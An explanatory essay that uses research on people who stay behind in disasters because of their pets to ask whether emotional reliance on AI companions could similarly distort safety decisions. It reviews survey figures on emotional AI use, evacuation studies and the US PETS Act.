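# What evacuation failures involving pets suggest about emotional reliance on AI companions

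## Evacuation failure, AI companions and emotional reliance

When officials tell people to evacuate before a wildfire, flood or hurricane, some stay because they will not abandon an animal. Other people now have close relationships with conversational AI systems and treat them as friends, confidants or partners. If people risk their lives for a pet, might they make similar choices for an AI companion? The question also matters outside disasters, because companies change and withdraw AI models, sometimes for safety reasons, and a user who depends on one may resist.

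### Orders to leave, and households that stay

An evacuation order usually comes from whoever runs the local emergency response. In the United States that may be a governor, a county official, a mayor or a sheriff, depending on state law. In Britain the police generally advise people to leave and have little power to force an adult to go.

Officials often use two grades of evacuation order. A voluntary order, which California calls an evacuation warning, tells people to get ready and tells anyone who needs extra time to leave at once. California's standard wording includes people with pets and livestock among those who should leave at once. A mandatory order means that the threat to life is immediate. Refusing to leave is an offence in many US states, and Texas law lets a mayor or county judge authorise reasonable force and lets the government later bill people who stayed for the cost of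 a rescue. Even so, police seldom drag people out of their homes. A mandatory order more reliably means that roads will close once people have left, and that anyone who stays may not get help.

A household that refuses to evacuate puts other people at risk too. It may call for help later, when there is water or smoke across the road. A crew then has to drive into an area that everyone else is leaving, and it cannot answer other calls while it looks for the house. In hurricanes, many emergency services keep their vehicles off the road once sustained winds pass roughly 40 to 50 miles an hour, so relatives and neighbours may try to reach the house themselves.

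Evacuation failure means that a household stays in a danger zone after officials issue a mandatory or voluntary order to leave. In pet evacuation failure, the people leave but the animal stays behind. The people are then out of immediate danger, and the risk to them comes mainly from re-entry, which means going back into the zone before officials declare it safe, often to fetch the animal. Co-evacuation, in which people and animals leave together, avoids both failures and became a goal of US disaster planning after Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

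### What an AI companion consists of

*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition of an AI companion as a robot or conversational agent with enough intelligence, autonomy and social skill to keep up long-term relationships with users. This definition is based on the product's abilities, but how a person uses the product is more useful for questions about risk. In this section, an AI companion means a conversational AI system that a person uses for an ongoing social or romantic relationship, whether or not anyone sold it for that purpose.

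Most of these relationships seem to form on products that aren't labelled as companions. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reanalyzes survey answers from 467 US and UK adults who talk to AI socially. Of the companions they named, 74.9% were general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and 19.7% were dedicated apps such as Replika or Kindroid. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 52 emotionally engaged users in China. Of these, 35 described the AI as a romantic partner, yet the two systems the interviewees used most, Doubao and DeepSeek, are general assistants.

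An AI companion feels like one character to the user but consists of several pieces of technology. The user types a message into an app, which sends it to a computer, usually a server that the company runs. Software there combines instructions describing the character, notes about the user, the recent conversation and the new message into one long text. The model, a large neural network that produces language, generates a reply from this text, and the app displays it. The persona is the name, character and manner of speaking that the user recognises as their companion. It is distinct from the model, since one model can supply thousands of personas and a company can put a new model behind an existing persona.

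A typical model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so the software has to supply information about past conversations each time. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, built this kind of memory for half the participants in a month-long trial. A second model summarised each day's chat, recording facts about the user, their preferences and feelings, past advice, and anything the AI had claimed about its own identity. The software then added the summaries to the chat model's instructions. Asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, participants with the summaries gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for those without.

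A user who saves every chat log has not saved the whole companion, because only part of its persona sits in written instructions and the rest comes from the model. Kirk and colleagues steered the warmth of their model, Llama 3.1, by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity and varying the pattern's strength. The model's manner ranged from affectionate and friendly to cold and formal. When simulated users told a strongly steered model to change its manner, its warmth score moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Participants whose AI had no memory still found the warmer versions more personal, by about 13 points in 100.

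| Part | What a user can carry or copy | How a user can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The whole file, if the developer has published it for download; otherwise nothing | The company replaces or withdraws it |
| Persona | The written description: name, backstory, instructions | An update changes the model or the company's own hidden instructions |
| Stored memories | Chat logs and saved notes, where the app offers an export | A reset, a deleted account, a lost file |
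| App | A fresh installation on another phone | A ban, or the company closes |
| Server or home device | A laptop can go in the car; a company's server cannot | An outage or closure; for a home device, also fire, flood or theft |

Removal is any outage, update, shutdown or ban that takes a companion away from its user. A common cause is model retirement, in which a company withdraws a model, usually in favour of a newer one. In *Emotional Reliance on AI*, Cheong, Chen and colleagues quote one of thirteen researchers at a workshop: "There is always a company behind the service." Users and engineers may also disagree about whether a companion has been removed. After major updates to Replika and ChatGPT, some users who could still open the app described their chatbot as "gone" or "someone else" (Boles, *Chatbot attachment issues*, 2026).

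These details matter for evacuation because they affect separation risk, which is how much a person believes that leaving raises the chance of losing the companion. A fire at the user's home doesn't destroy a companion that runs on a company's server, and the user needs only a charged phone and a signal to reach it. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, found that 60% of US adults who use AI for social or personal purposes generally reach it by phone, and another 19% use a phone and a computer about equally. A companion that runs on a desktop computer at home, with no backup, is more like an animal because somebody has to carry it out.

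### Frequent use, attachment and reliance

People can use a chatbot all day without caring about it, which is ordinary frequent use. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), one respondent to the same US survey described AI as a tool customised to their preferences and said they would drop it for a better one "with zero emotional response".

Attachment is an emotional bond that makes closeness comforting and separation distressing. Another respondent, lying down exhausted at the end of the day, found the AI "a comforting companion". This comfort is one part of attachment, and the other would be distress when the service went down.

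Emotional reliance goes further, in that a person depends on an AI system for comfort or company so much that losing it would impair their wellbeing or judgement. A respondent whose poor health keeps them isolated wrote, "I do rely on AI to fulfill my social needs." It is a plausible inference, but still an inference, that losing the AI would harm this person.

Researchers can measure separation distress and reliance separately, at least roughly. In Kirk and colleagues' repeated-exposure trial, every participant was due to talk to the AI for five to ten minutes each weekday, so differences in planned use do not explain the results. Once a week, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", a proxy for separation distress. To measure reliance, they also rated whether they wished they could talk to the AI about problems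 between sessions and whether they had used its information or acted on its advice. Sadness scores, out of 100, were 6.0 points higher with warm versions of the model than with cold ones, but reliance scores were only 2.7 points higher. The topic had a larger effect on reliance, which was 8.6 points higher among people who discussed their emotional lives than among those who discussed UK policy. Sadness and reliance therefore do not simply rise together. However, the trial's reliance score measures something much milder than emotional reliance as defined above, since following a tip about sleep would count towards it.

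Chen and colleagues reached a compatible result with a different method, a questionnaire based on their interviews. When they tested it on 673 Chinese users, separation anxiety formed its own component, alongside emotional investment, romantic intimacy and the sense that the AI's feelings are real.

Julian De Freitas, a Harvard Business School researcher who studies companion apps, told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can give people security and support. Similarly, people can love a dog and still put it in the car and leave. Reliance becomes a worry for safety decisions when it is strong enough to distort judgement, and how often someone uses a companion is a poor indicator of that.

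### How many people use AI this way

The main British figures come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Of 2,028 UK adults surveyed, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. The respondents had signed up for the month-long trial and answered before it began in spring 2025. Researchers asked how often they had used AI for "companionship, emotional support or social interaction", with seven possible answers from "Every day" to "Never". Someone who had talked to an AI about a bad day at work on one evening would count among the 33%. People with an ongoing relationship with an AI are more likely to be found among the daily users, who numbered about 80. Among those who reported any such use, 68% had used general-purpose AI and 5% had used a product designed for companionship.

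The American figure rests on a looser question. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), a press release of 2 September, announced that 27% of US adults who use the internet have "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI. The polling firm YouGov had done the interviews in May. It asked a sample of 4,031 internet-using adults which ways they had used AI in the past six months, and anyone who used chatbots at least occasionally and ticked one of seven purposes counted towards the 27%:

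- amusing or entertaining themselves
- sharing thoughts and experiences
- asking for advice on personal matters
- companionship when lonely
- discussing feelings or things on their mind
- roleplaying situations they might face
- romantic chat

"Significant" overstates the first of these, which was enough on its own for a person to qualify. According to Rainie and Husser, who directed the survey, 66% of the qualifying group had used AI for entertainment, 20% when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. That means about 5% of internet-using adults had turned to AI out of loneliness and between 2% and 3% for romance. In the qualifying group, 45% described the relationship as "just a tool". The closest measure of attachment is how much people would miss talking to AI about personal matters. In the same group, 24% would miss it "a lot", which is 6% or 7% of internet-using adults, while 36% would not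 miss it at all. Press accounts, including Boles's, have sometimes reported the headline figure as 27% of Americans, when it is 27% of internet-using adults.

A second British survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), covered AI companions specifically. Of the 2,002 adults surveyed in December 2025, 20.2% had at some time used an AI companion, for example on Replika or Character.AI. Nearly a third of these users had done so only once or twice, while 7.6% of them, or about 1.5% of the whole sample, did so daily. Emotional use of ordinary chatbots was more common. Among people who used a chatbot at least weekly, 31% used it for personal and emotional support. The question's examples of such support were talking through relationship problems and asking for help with important decisions.

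The figures from both British samples are probably too high. Participants were recruited through Prolific, an online panel that pays people to take part in studies, and 92.7% of the respondents in Enock and Margetts had used a chatbot, against 58% in an Ipsos study for the BBC that the paper cites. But the Institute's figures date from the first half of 2025, and use has grown since. I think a few per cent of adults are likely to have a bond strong enough to matter in an emergency, far fewer than a quarter or a third. In the United States that would still be several million people. None of these surveys tested whether the bond affects anyone's judgement under threat.

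The comparison between these users and people who stay behind for an animal is an analogy, and evidence about pets cannot by itself show what anyone would do for an AI companion. Each step of the analogy must be tested separately: the bond, the belief that leaving puts the companion at risk, and the decision to stay.

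## Why people stay behind for their animals

After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, a blind, elderly woman refused to leave her home until rescuers agreed to bring her dog. Nolen (2005) took the story from CNN for *Katrina's other victims*, and there are many like it. It is harder to establish how often animals keep people in danger. Most accounts rely on a poll figure of 44%, and many apply it to the wrong group of people.

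### The 44% from the Katrina poll

The polling firm Harris Interactive carried out the survey for the Fritz Institute (2006), a disaster relief organisation. In November 2005 and January 2006 it polled 1,089 adults who had lived in Louisiana, Alabama or Mississippi before the storm. By then they were spread across 25 states, and most answered online.

Later accounts differ on who the 44% refers to. Faunalytics' *Katrina Survey Reveals Inadequate Immediate Relief Provided To The Vulnerable*, a summary on an animal-research site, applies it to all "victims" of the hurricane. Carleton University's *Gone to the dogs disasters and the pet perspective* and the Florida broadcaster WGCU (2025) apply it to everyone who did not evacuate, though WGCU rounds it to "nearly half".

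The institute's own press release supports neither version. In the poll, 42% of respondents had stayed behind. Of those, 28% lacked the means to leave, for example because they had no car or nowhere to go, and another 32% chose to stay for other reasons. The 44% is the share of this second group who named pets as a factor. They could name several factors, and 82% of them said they did not want to leave their homes.

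So about 14% of the people who stayed (44% of 32%) said a pet was one of their reasons. That is about 6% of everyone polled, or roughly 64 people. WGCU puts the number of people who did not evacuate at 150,000 to 200,000. If the poll's shares applied to them, the correct share would mean that 21,000 to 28,000 people stayed at least partly for a pet, while "nearly half" would mean some 66,000 to 88,000.

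Even the 14% figure could be too low or too high. A person with a dog and no car may have been counted as lacking the means to leave, and the release gives no reasons for the remaining 40% of those who stayed. But the percentages overlap so much that well over half of the people who named a pet must also have named their home, and some of them would probably have stayed without the pet.

### The Yuba County flood

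Finding out whether pet owners stay behind more often than other people requires comparing them with households that have no pets. *Human and Pet-related Risk Factors for Household Evacuation Failure* (Heath, Kass and colleagues, 2001) made this comparison after a flood in Yuba County, California. Officials issued a voluntary evacuation notice on the morning of 1 January 1997 and a mandatory order after a levee broke the next day. In July, interviewers phoned random numbers in the area and questioned 397 households that had been under notice, all of which had had at least 36 hours to leave.

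In the best-known study of the subject, 20.9% of households with pets failed to evacuate, compared with 16.3% of those without pets and 19.4% overall. The p-value for the gap between the two groups was 0.11, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 11% of the time if pets made no difference. Researchers usually look for a figure below 5%, so the study did not firmly establish that pet owners stay more often.

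The paper's raw counts don't match these rates. Of the 397 households, 203 had pets and left, 50 had no pets and left, 100 had pets and stayed, and 44 had no pets and stayed. In total, 144 households stayed, or 36% of the sample, while the true rate was 19.4%. The group sizes are close to 200, 50, 100 and 50, which suggests that the interviewers filled a quota for each group. Researchers often do this when the outcome they want to study is uncommon, but it means that raw shares of the sample don't measure how often people stayed. They would even reverse the result here, since 33% of the pet owners in the sample stayed and 47% of the others did. The published rates of 20.9% and 16.3% average out to 19.4% if about two-thirds of local households had pets, which is plausible, so they seem to describe the whole area under evacuation notice.

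The paper's figures on children come from the enlarged sample, in which 25.8% of households with children stayed, compared with 45.9% of those without. Both shares are well above the overall rate. The odds ratio is a safer measure because this kind of sampling distorts it much less. The odds of staying (the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving) were 0.4 times as high for households with children as for those without, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 0.8. Among pet owners, too, households without children were more likely to stay.

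The number of animals also mattered. *Pet Ownership and Evacuation Prior to Hurricane Irene* (Hunt, Bogue and Rohrbaugh, 2012) gives the Yuba odds ratios as 1.5 for owning more dogs and 1.2 for owning more cats. If each extra dog multiplied the odds of staying by 1.5, a household whose chance of staying was 20% with one dog would have a 27% chance with two and a 36% chance with three.

This gradient by number of animals is better evidence than the comparison between owners and non-owners, because many owners have one animal that is easy to move, and they dilute any effect among people with four or five. Still, people who keep five animals may differ from their neighbours in other ways that could keep them at home, such as having more land or less money.

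### How many failures pets account for

Epidemiologists can convert a gap between two rates into a share of cases. They take the rate among people with a risk factor, subtract the rate among people without it, and divide by the rate among people with it. For the Yuba pet owners this gives

(20.9 − 16.3) / 20.9 = 0.22

If owning pets caused the whole gap, it accounted for 22% of evacuation failures among pet-owning households and 16% of all failures, or (19.4 − 16.3) / 19.4. The second figure is smaller because some of the households that stayed had no pets. With a p-value of 0.11, the true share could be zero. The share among pet-owning households could also be higher than 22% if families with children are more likely both to own pets and to evacuate, because that would hide part of the effect.

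In *Challenges of Managing Animals in Disasters in the U.S.*, Heath and Linnabary (2015) attribute 20% to 30% of all human evacuation failures to pet ownership, citing "multiple studies of actual evacuations". The 22% from the Yuba study falls within that range but covers only pet owners. The corresponding figure for all households, 16%, falls below it. Heath also led the Yuba study, so the review is not an independent check on it.

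*Understanding vulnerability to flood-induced disasters* (Del Prete, Valente and colleagues, 2025) reviews 98 studies from high-income countries. It reports that 20% of people who refused to evacuate cited pets as their primary reason, and that pet owners in North Carolina were 52% more likely to stay. In Yuba, owners were 28% more likely to stay. Converted in the same way, the North Carolina figure would mean that pets accounted for 34% of owners' failures to evacuate.

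| Source | Group | Share of failures linked to pets |
|---|---|---|
| Fritz Institute | People who stayed during Katrina | 14% named a pet among their reasons |
| Heath and colleagues | All Yuba households that stayed | 16%, if the link is causal |
| Heath and colleagues | Yuba pet owners who stayed | 22%, if the link is causal |
| Heath and Linnabary | All evacuation failures | 20% to 30% |
| Del Prete and colleagues | People who refused to evacuate | 20% gave pets as their primary reason |

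These figures measure different things. People who sincerely name the dog as a reason might have stayed anyway, and a difference in rates can come from something else that pet owners have in common. The effect also varies between disasters, and Hunt and her co-authors found no significant difference between owners and non-owners in Hurricane Irene. Animals plausibly play a part in something like a fifth of refusals. That is a lot of people in a large evacuation, but most of those who stay do so for other reasons.

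### What people say they would do

Surveys about hypothetical disasters produce much larger numbers. In the American Kennel Club's *AKC Survey Finds Majority of Owners Would Defy Emergency Evacuation Orders* (2006), 62% of respondents said they would defy the authorities and stay if they had to go somewhere that would not take their pets. The 1,006 respondents had volunteered for the survey, and the club says in its notes that the results are "for anecdotal purposes only".

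Zogby (2005) polled 3,185 US adults about two weeks after Katrina and got a similar answer from pet owners, 61% of whom said they would be likely to refuse an evacuation order if they could not take their pets. But 24% of people without pets said the same. They had no pets to take, so they were presumably expressing sympathy with the owners they had just seen on television. The same sympathy probably influenced some of the pet owners' answers.

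Actual behaviour in Yuba looked different. Heath, in *An epidemiological study of public and animal health consequences of pet ownership*, his doctoral dissertation on the flood, reports that about 20% of the pet-owning households that evacuated did not take their pet. Combined with the 20.9% that stayed, this gives a rough picture of 100 pet-owning households under notice:

- 63 left with their animals
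- 16 left without them
- 21 stayed, of which 4 or 5 did so because of the animals, if the link is causal

For every household that stayed because of an animal, about three left an animal behind. This doesn't directly refute the 62%, because the Kennel Club's survey asked about a forced choice that most Yuba households avoided. In that survey, 97% said they would take their pets with them if they evacuated. Many people who left an animal may also have expected to be home within a day or two. Still, the figures suggest that a forced choice is less common than the surveys imply, and that people who face one often leave without the animal.

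An animal can also be a reason to leave. Bansal, Parzniewski and colleagues (2025), in *The Roles of Companion Animals in the Relationship Between Disaster Risk Perception*, compared how willing people with and without animals said they were to evacuate for hurricanes of different strengths. The two groups were about equally willing when they saw little risk, but the people with animals were significantly more willing when they saw a high risk. However, people with several animals were more likely to leave at low perceived risk and less likely at high perceived risk. These are again stated intentions, but they may help explain why studies of real evacuations disagree. An owner who can take the animal has an extra reason to get out early, while an owner with too many to move may see no good way to leave.

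### The fear of separation

People who stay home for a pet usually believe that leaving means losing it. During Katrina this belief was often correct. Nolen writes that the Red Cross barred all animals except service animals from its shelters and that federal relief organisations kept pets off rescue vehicles. WGCU reports that helicopter crews told families on rooftops that their pets could not come, and that some people then stayed on the roof. Heath and colleagues note that owners may also refuse to evacuate if they expect a shelter to turn their animals away.

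Hunt and her co-authors cite a Gallup survey of Katrina survivors in which people who evacuated were 1.65 times as likely to lose a pet as people who stayed. The comparison leaves out anyone who stayed for an animal and drowned with it, so it is a badly misleading guide to what was best for the household. It is still a fairly good guide to what a frightened owner might reasonably have expected to happen to the dog.

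Losing the animal can do lasting harm. Melissa Hunt, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, led an earlier study of pet owners affected by Hurricane Katrina. People who had lost a pet had more symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress than people the storm had displaced. Those who had lost both a home and a pet were about as unwell as those who had lost only a pet. In *The tie between pets and people in disasters* (Penn Current, 2012), Hunt said that losing a pet had upset some owners more than losing a home.

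People who lost pets may have been more distressed to begin with, or may have had a worse time in the storm, which is a weakness of any such study. Lowe, Rhodes and colleagues could better address the first problem in *The impact of pet loss on the perceived social support*, because their 365 participants, mostly low-income African American single mothers, already belonged to an education study and had completed two of the three rounds of surveys before the hurricanes. Sixty-three of the women lost a pet, and pet loss predicted distress afterwards.

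Grief after a disaster makes the fear of that grief easier to understand, though it does not prove that the fear kept anyone at home. People also take risks in other settings to avoid losing an animal. *The Psychological Impact of Forced Human-Pet Separation*, a Neuroscience News summary of a review of 42 articles, describes people who stayed homeless for longer while they looked for somewhere that accepted pets, and others who delayed leaving an abusive partner.

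### Carriers, cats and lost time

In the evacuations that researchers studied most closely, finding somewhere to go was rarely the main obstacle, although shelter rules attracted most of the attention after Katrina. One of these evacuations followed a hazardous chemical spill in Weyauwega, Wisconsin, in 1996, when residents had only a few hours' notice. Heath, Voeks and Glickman (2001) surveyed 241 pet-owning households there by post for *Epidemiologic features of pet evacuation failure in a rapid-onset disaster*. Nearly 80% of the households that took their pets stayed with friends or family, and not knowing where to house a pet was only a minor concern. *Risk factors for pet evacuation failure after a slow-onset disaster* reports that more than 90% of owners arranged housing for their pets without help after the Yuba flood. This would be much harder for people without a car or a relative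 nearby, and many of the people Katrina trapped had neither.

The bigger problem was getting the animal out of the house. In Yuba, many pet-owning households stayed because they had several pets, kept their dogs outdoors or had no cat carrier. Owners who evacuated were twice as likely to leave a cat behind as a dog, and the odds of leaving a cat were 14.3 times as high in homes without a carrier. The confidence interval for those odds runs from 1.3 to 160.7, so a carrier seems to help, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Heath told Nolen that owners refuse to leave mainly because they have too many animals and no proper plans for them.

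Having a carrier is not enough to evacuate a pet, because the owner still has to get the animal into it. *Pet Loss in an Urban Firestorm* (Irvine and Andre, 2023) includes an interview with a woman who received no official warning of Colorado's Marshall Fire. She was putting out her recycling when a neighbour drove past and shouted at her to get out. She ran inside for her three cats but could not get them into their carriers, and eventually she left without them. Someone with three cats has to catch each one, often while the smoke alarm is sounding and the cats are under a bed.

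These attempts take time. A Yuba household with 36 hours' notice could spend an afternoon looking for a cat and still leave safely. In the Marshall Fire, officials sent the first mandatory orders at 11:47 a.m., and about twenty minutes later the fire had engulfed the first home in the town of Superior. In a fire that fast, someone can die looking for a pet even if they never decided to stay.

Some people also freeze, so a household can fail to evacuate without anyone refusing to go. In interviews about Australian bushfires, the psychologist Joshua Trigg identified "action paralysis" as one influence on how animal owners behaved under threat. This evidence is thinner than the evidence on carriers because it relies on people's memories of very frightening hours.

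Open refusal tends to come late, when rescuers arrive and the animal still has no place in the boat. The refusal is often conditional. The blind woman in New Orleans did not object to leaving her home, but she told her rescuers, "My dog goes where I go". Her case fits Heath's view in 2005 that helping with pets is "really a good way to get people to evacuate".

### Going back in

After the Wisconsin spill, 119 of the 241 households took their pets with them. Of the 122 that did not, 98 (80%) later tried to rescue them. Heath's dissertation reports that more than 80% of the people who re-entered the evacuated area in the Yuba flood did so to rescue a pet, but this is a share of those who went back, not of those who left pets behind.

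Heath and Linnabary call re-entry for pets rare but very dangerous. Few people who evacuate from a flood go back at all. More people may be tempted to return after a chemical spill, because their houses are still standing and the danger is often invisible. In Weyauwega, the households most likely to leave pets behind were those that thought the area was safe for the animals. According to Irvine and Andre, officials had expected the response to take several hours, but it took more than two weeks. Owners who had left only one bowl of water would have had good reason to worry by the second day. *Providing for Pets During Disasters* describes illegal returns by owners and a rescue operation in which the National Guard fetched pets in armoured vehicles.

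Officials who control the roads cannot always tell why someone wants to enter an evacuated area. The Federal Highway Administration reproduces a news story about a deputy who would escort only people who had left medicines behind. Ms Hartley told him she had forgotten her mother's blood pressure medication and her own glucose monitor. She came back with a pet, Hershey, on her lap, but Rex was still at home.

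The Wisconsin figures suggest that most owners who tried to rescue a pet had meant to be away briefly and wanted their animals back when the absence lasted longer than expected. This explanation is simpler than Heath and Linnabary's. They think most such owners act because of peer pressure and news stories about abandoned animals, which may be true of some.

### Leaving an animal behind

Heath and Linnabary argue that pet evacuations fail mainly because owners have weak bonds with their pets. The two veterinary studies from 2001 support this up to a point. In both the chemical spill and the flood, owners who scored low on attachment and commitment were more likely to leave their animals. Pets without collars and pets that had not seen a vet in the past year were also left behind more often.

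The flood study compared 102 households that took their pets with 101 that did not. The near-even split is again probably a product of the sampling, since Heath's dissertation puts the true share of evacuating households that left a pet at about 20%. The dissertation also complicates the weak-bond explanation, because low attachment and commitment were associated with leaving a dog behind but not a cat. For cats, the lack of a carrier mattered.

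Irvine and Andre challenge the explanation more directly. The Marshall Fire destroyed 1,084 homes within six hours on 30 December 2021, a weekday between Christmas and New Year when many residents were at work or travelling. The researchers estimate that more than 1,000 pets died. Recipients confirmed only 19% of the 24,289 emergency notifications that the sheriff's office sent. One man told the researchers, "I thought I'd have time to get home." He left work to fetch his cat, but a drive that normally took 15 to 20 minutes took nearly two hours, and his street was closed when he arrived.

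All eight owners whom Irvine and Andre interviewed said they had been unable to get home, and all expressed grief and guilt. One, who had also lost her house, said that "it's the pets we grieve". The sample was small and very unlikely to include indifferent owners, because the researchers recruited through a Facebook group for people searching for lost pets. The study therefore can't show that weak bonds are unimportant in general, but it does show that devoted owners can lose animals when roads close before they get home, and that a pet left behind is poor evidence of how its owner felt.

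Another problem with using carriers, collars and vet visits to measure a bond is that they all cost money. A person who loves a cat but cannot afford a vet would look weakly attached. A missing carrier is an even worse measure, because it also makes the cat harder to move, whatever the owner feels. Irvine and Andre point out that after Katrina, residents with lower incomes were more likely to leave animals behind.

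In the veterinary studies, a strong bond made people more likely to take the animal along, which is the safest outcome for everyone. Whether it also makes people more likely to stay is less clear. Faunalytics' *Dimensions Of The Human-Animal Bond And Evacuation Decisions* summarises a survey after Hurricane Ike, which found that greater commitment to pets lowered the odds of leaving but that attachment did not predict it. The Yuba researchers measured both, yet their summary attributes the failures to the number of animals and the difficulty of moving them. Most likely, love for an animal keeps people in danger mainly when something also stops them from taking the animal with them.

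### A simple model of the choice

A small amount of algebra makes the interaction between the bond and the obstacle easier to see. The model here is only an illustration and comes from no study. In it, a person leaves if

pL > C + sB

The left side is the benefit of leaving. Leaving reduces the person's probability of serious harm by p, and L is the weight they give that harm. C represents the ordinary drawbacks of leaving, such as a hotel bill, lost wages or worry about looters. Separation risk, s, is here the risk of losing the animal, and B is the value of the bond.

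Suppose p is 0.1, L is 100, C is 3 and B is 50, so pL is 10. An owner who expects a shelter to turn the dog away might put s at 0.8. The right side is then 3 + 40 = 43, well above 10, and the owner stays. If a neighbour offers a car and a spare room that takes dogs, s might fall to 0.05. The right side is then 3 + 2.5 = 5.5, and the owner leaves. The danger and the owner's love for the dog are the same in both cases. With these numbers, the owner leaves if s is below 0.14 and stays if it is above.

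The model can also reproduce several findings from real evacuations. A second, equally valued animal doubles B to 100. At a separation risk of 0.08, someone with one animal would leave (3 + 4 = 7) and someone with two would stay (3 + 8 = 11), even before counting the trouble of a second carrier. Children increase L because they could be harmed too. If L rises from 100 to 500, then pL is 50, and a household with one animal leaves even when s is 0.8.

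Separation risk can also be negative. An owner who can take the dog and thinks it would die in the house believes that leaving lowers the chance of losing it. If s is −0.2, the right side is 3 − 10 = −7, and the bond is a reason to leave. This matches what Bansal and colleagues found among owners who saw a high risk.

The numbers have no natural unit, and the s in the model is a belief that none of these findings measures directly. Carriers and animal counts are rough substitutes for it. The model also assumes that people weigh their options, but someone who has frozen isn't doing that.

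The model is worst at explaining why people stayed on rooftops in New Orleans. For a person surrounded by rising water, p might be 0.9, so that pL is 90. With the other values unchanged, even the certain loss of the dog would raise the right side only to 53, so the person should climb into the helicopter. Some people stayed, perhaps because they did not believe the water would reach them, valued the animal almost as much as their own lives, or felt unable to leave it to drown. Refusing to leave can also be a way of bargaining, and it worked for the blind woman, whose rescuers agreed to take the dog.

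## What changed in pet evacuation after Hurricane Katrina

Before 2005, most American disaster plans covered people but not their pets. This changed within about a year of Hurricane Katrina. Congress told emergency planners to consider people with animals, and states and cities began to provide shelters, crates and transport for pets. These measures make evacuating owners less likely to lose their pets, so they offer some evidence on whether people leave more readily when they have less reason to fear separation.

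### The separations of 2005

Randy Covey, an animal rescue manager who spent weeks in New Orleans after the storm, recalls in Michigan Public's *A lesson learned after pets were left behind in Hurricane Katrina* (2025) that the official advice was "Just evacuate, leave your pets behind." In practice, the rules varied by crew. According to Animal People's *New Orleans pet evacuation crisis brings hope of rescue mandate* (2005), the Coast Guard and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) reportedly told commanders they could rescue animals or pass them by. National Guard aircraft often took them. So an owner waiting on a roof could not know whether the next crew would accept a dog.

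Some owners persuaded rescuers to take their pets. Diana Womble's house had stood in floodwater for six days when a boat reached her. She refused to board without her 15 cats, so the crew boxed them up and took them too. Gary Lee Mullins spent five days clinging to a tree with his 16-year-old dog. His rescuers would not take her, and he killed her because he thought she was too old to survive there alone. Billy Penny stayed at home because he was afraid to abandon his five cats and a dog he was minding for friends. His mother last heard his voice in a phone call as the water rose.

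The best-known separations happened at the Superdome, the New Orleans stadium that served as an emergency shelter. According to a CBS News photo caption, a homeless man named Joseph Barnes said he was not allowed in with his cat the day before the storm. Other people had animals inside. One woman looked after her cat there for four days in the heat, then had to abandon it because police would not let pets onto the buses leaving the city. Rescuers later collected 43 dogs and 16 cats from the building.

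Mary Foster, an Associated Press reporter, was in the crowd pushing towards the buses when a policeman took a dog from a little boy. The boy screamed the dog's name, "Snowball", and threw up. Foster looked for Snowball when an animal charity picked up the remaining pets but could not find him, and nobody ever identified the boy. She remembered a medium-sized mutt, but by the time of Hurricane Harvey, *How the chaos of Hurricane Katrina helped save pets from flooding* (Brulliard, 2017) described a small white dog that had become a national symbol. Tom Lantos, a California congressman, said the law on pets in disasters was "born at that moment". He and Christopher Shays of Connecticut introduced their bill on 22 September 2005, 24 days after Katrina reached Louisiana.

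Before Katrina, officials had shown that animals could travel with people. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, a US military task force moved 21,000 people to Guam and built a kennel with 250 spaces overnight. North Carolina set up a state animal response team after Hurricane Floyd in 1999. Palm Beach County in Florida had no such system during the hurricanes of 2004. When its animal shelter filled up, staff warned owners that they would put down any more animals left there, and they put down about 100 dogs and cats.

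### What the PETS Act requires

The bill that Lantos and Shays introduced would have required FEMA to withhold grants from communities that failed to set standards for evacuating pets. The *Pets Evacuation and Transportation Standards Act of 2006* (PETS Act), which President Bush signed on 6 October 2006, is less strict.

The main duty falls on the head of FEMA, who must ensure, when approving standards for state and local emergency plans, that the plans "take into account the needs of individuals with household pets and service animals" before, during and after a disaster. The law does not specify how, so a county could comply without opening a pet shelter in every town or carrying dogs on every bus. The pressure on local governments is financial. According to the Animal Legal Defense Fund's *The PETS Act*, they need such plans to qualify for federal disaster-planning funds.

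The Act also lets FEMA help states and local authorities pay to buy, build, lease or renovate shelters that take people with pets, in preparation for a disaster. It does not require FEMA to do so, so a state that asks for this money may not get it. After a disaster, FEMA can also pay for rescue, care and shelter for people with household pets and for the animals themselves, as part of the essential help that federal agencies can provide.

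Nothing in the Act gives an owner the right to bring a pet into a particular shelter, and it does not mention hotels. FEMA has given conflicting accounts of this. During Hurricane Irma in 2017, WPTV reproduced a FEMA page that marked as "TRUE" the report that emergency shelters had to accommodate pets. A year later, before Hurricane Florence, FEMA called a very similar report false and said that not all shelters accept pets, according to WYDaily (2018). The later answer fits the statute. Hunt and colleagues make the same mistake as the 2017 page in their study of Hurricane Irene, writing that every municipality must now have a pet-friendly shelter. The error could endanger an owner who drives through a storm to the nearest shelter and finds that it has no room for animals.

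FEMA has consistently said that the Act does not cover hotels. Snopes quotes its statement that this includes hotels in FEMA's own programme for housing evacuees. The Americans with Disabilities Act gives service animals, such as guide dogs, stronger protection by generally requiring shelters and hotels to admit them.

More than 30 states have since changed their disaster plans to cover animals, but early progress was slow. A survey of Ohio animal control agencies, published in 2010 and cited by Hunt and her colleagues, found that only a third had heard of the PETS Act and 12% had a written emergency plan. Federal preparedness funding for animals increased after the Act, but Heath and Linnabary report that most of the projects funded between 2006 and 2010 supported farm animals, not pets.

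### Shelters, crates and identity numbers

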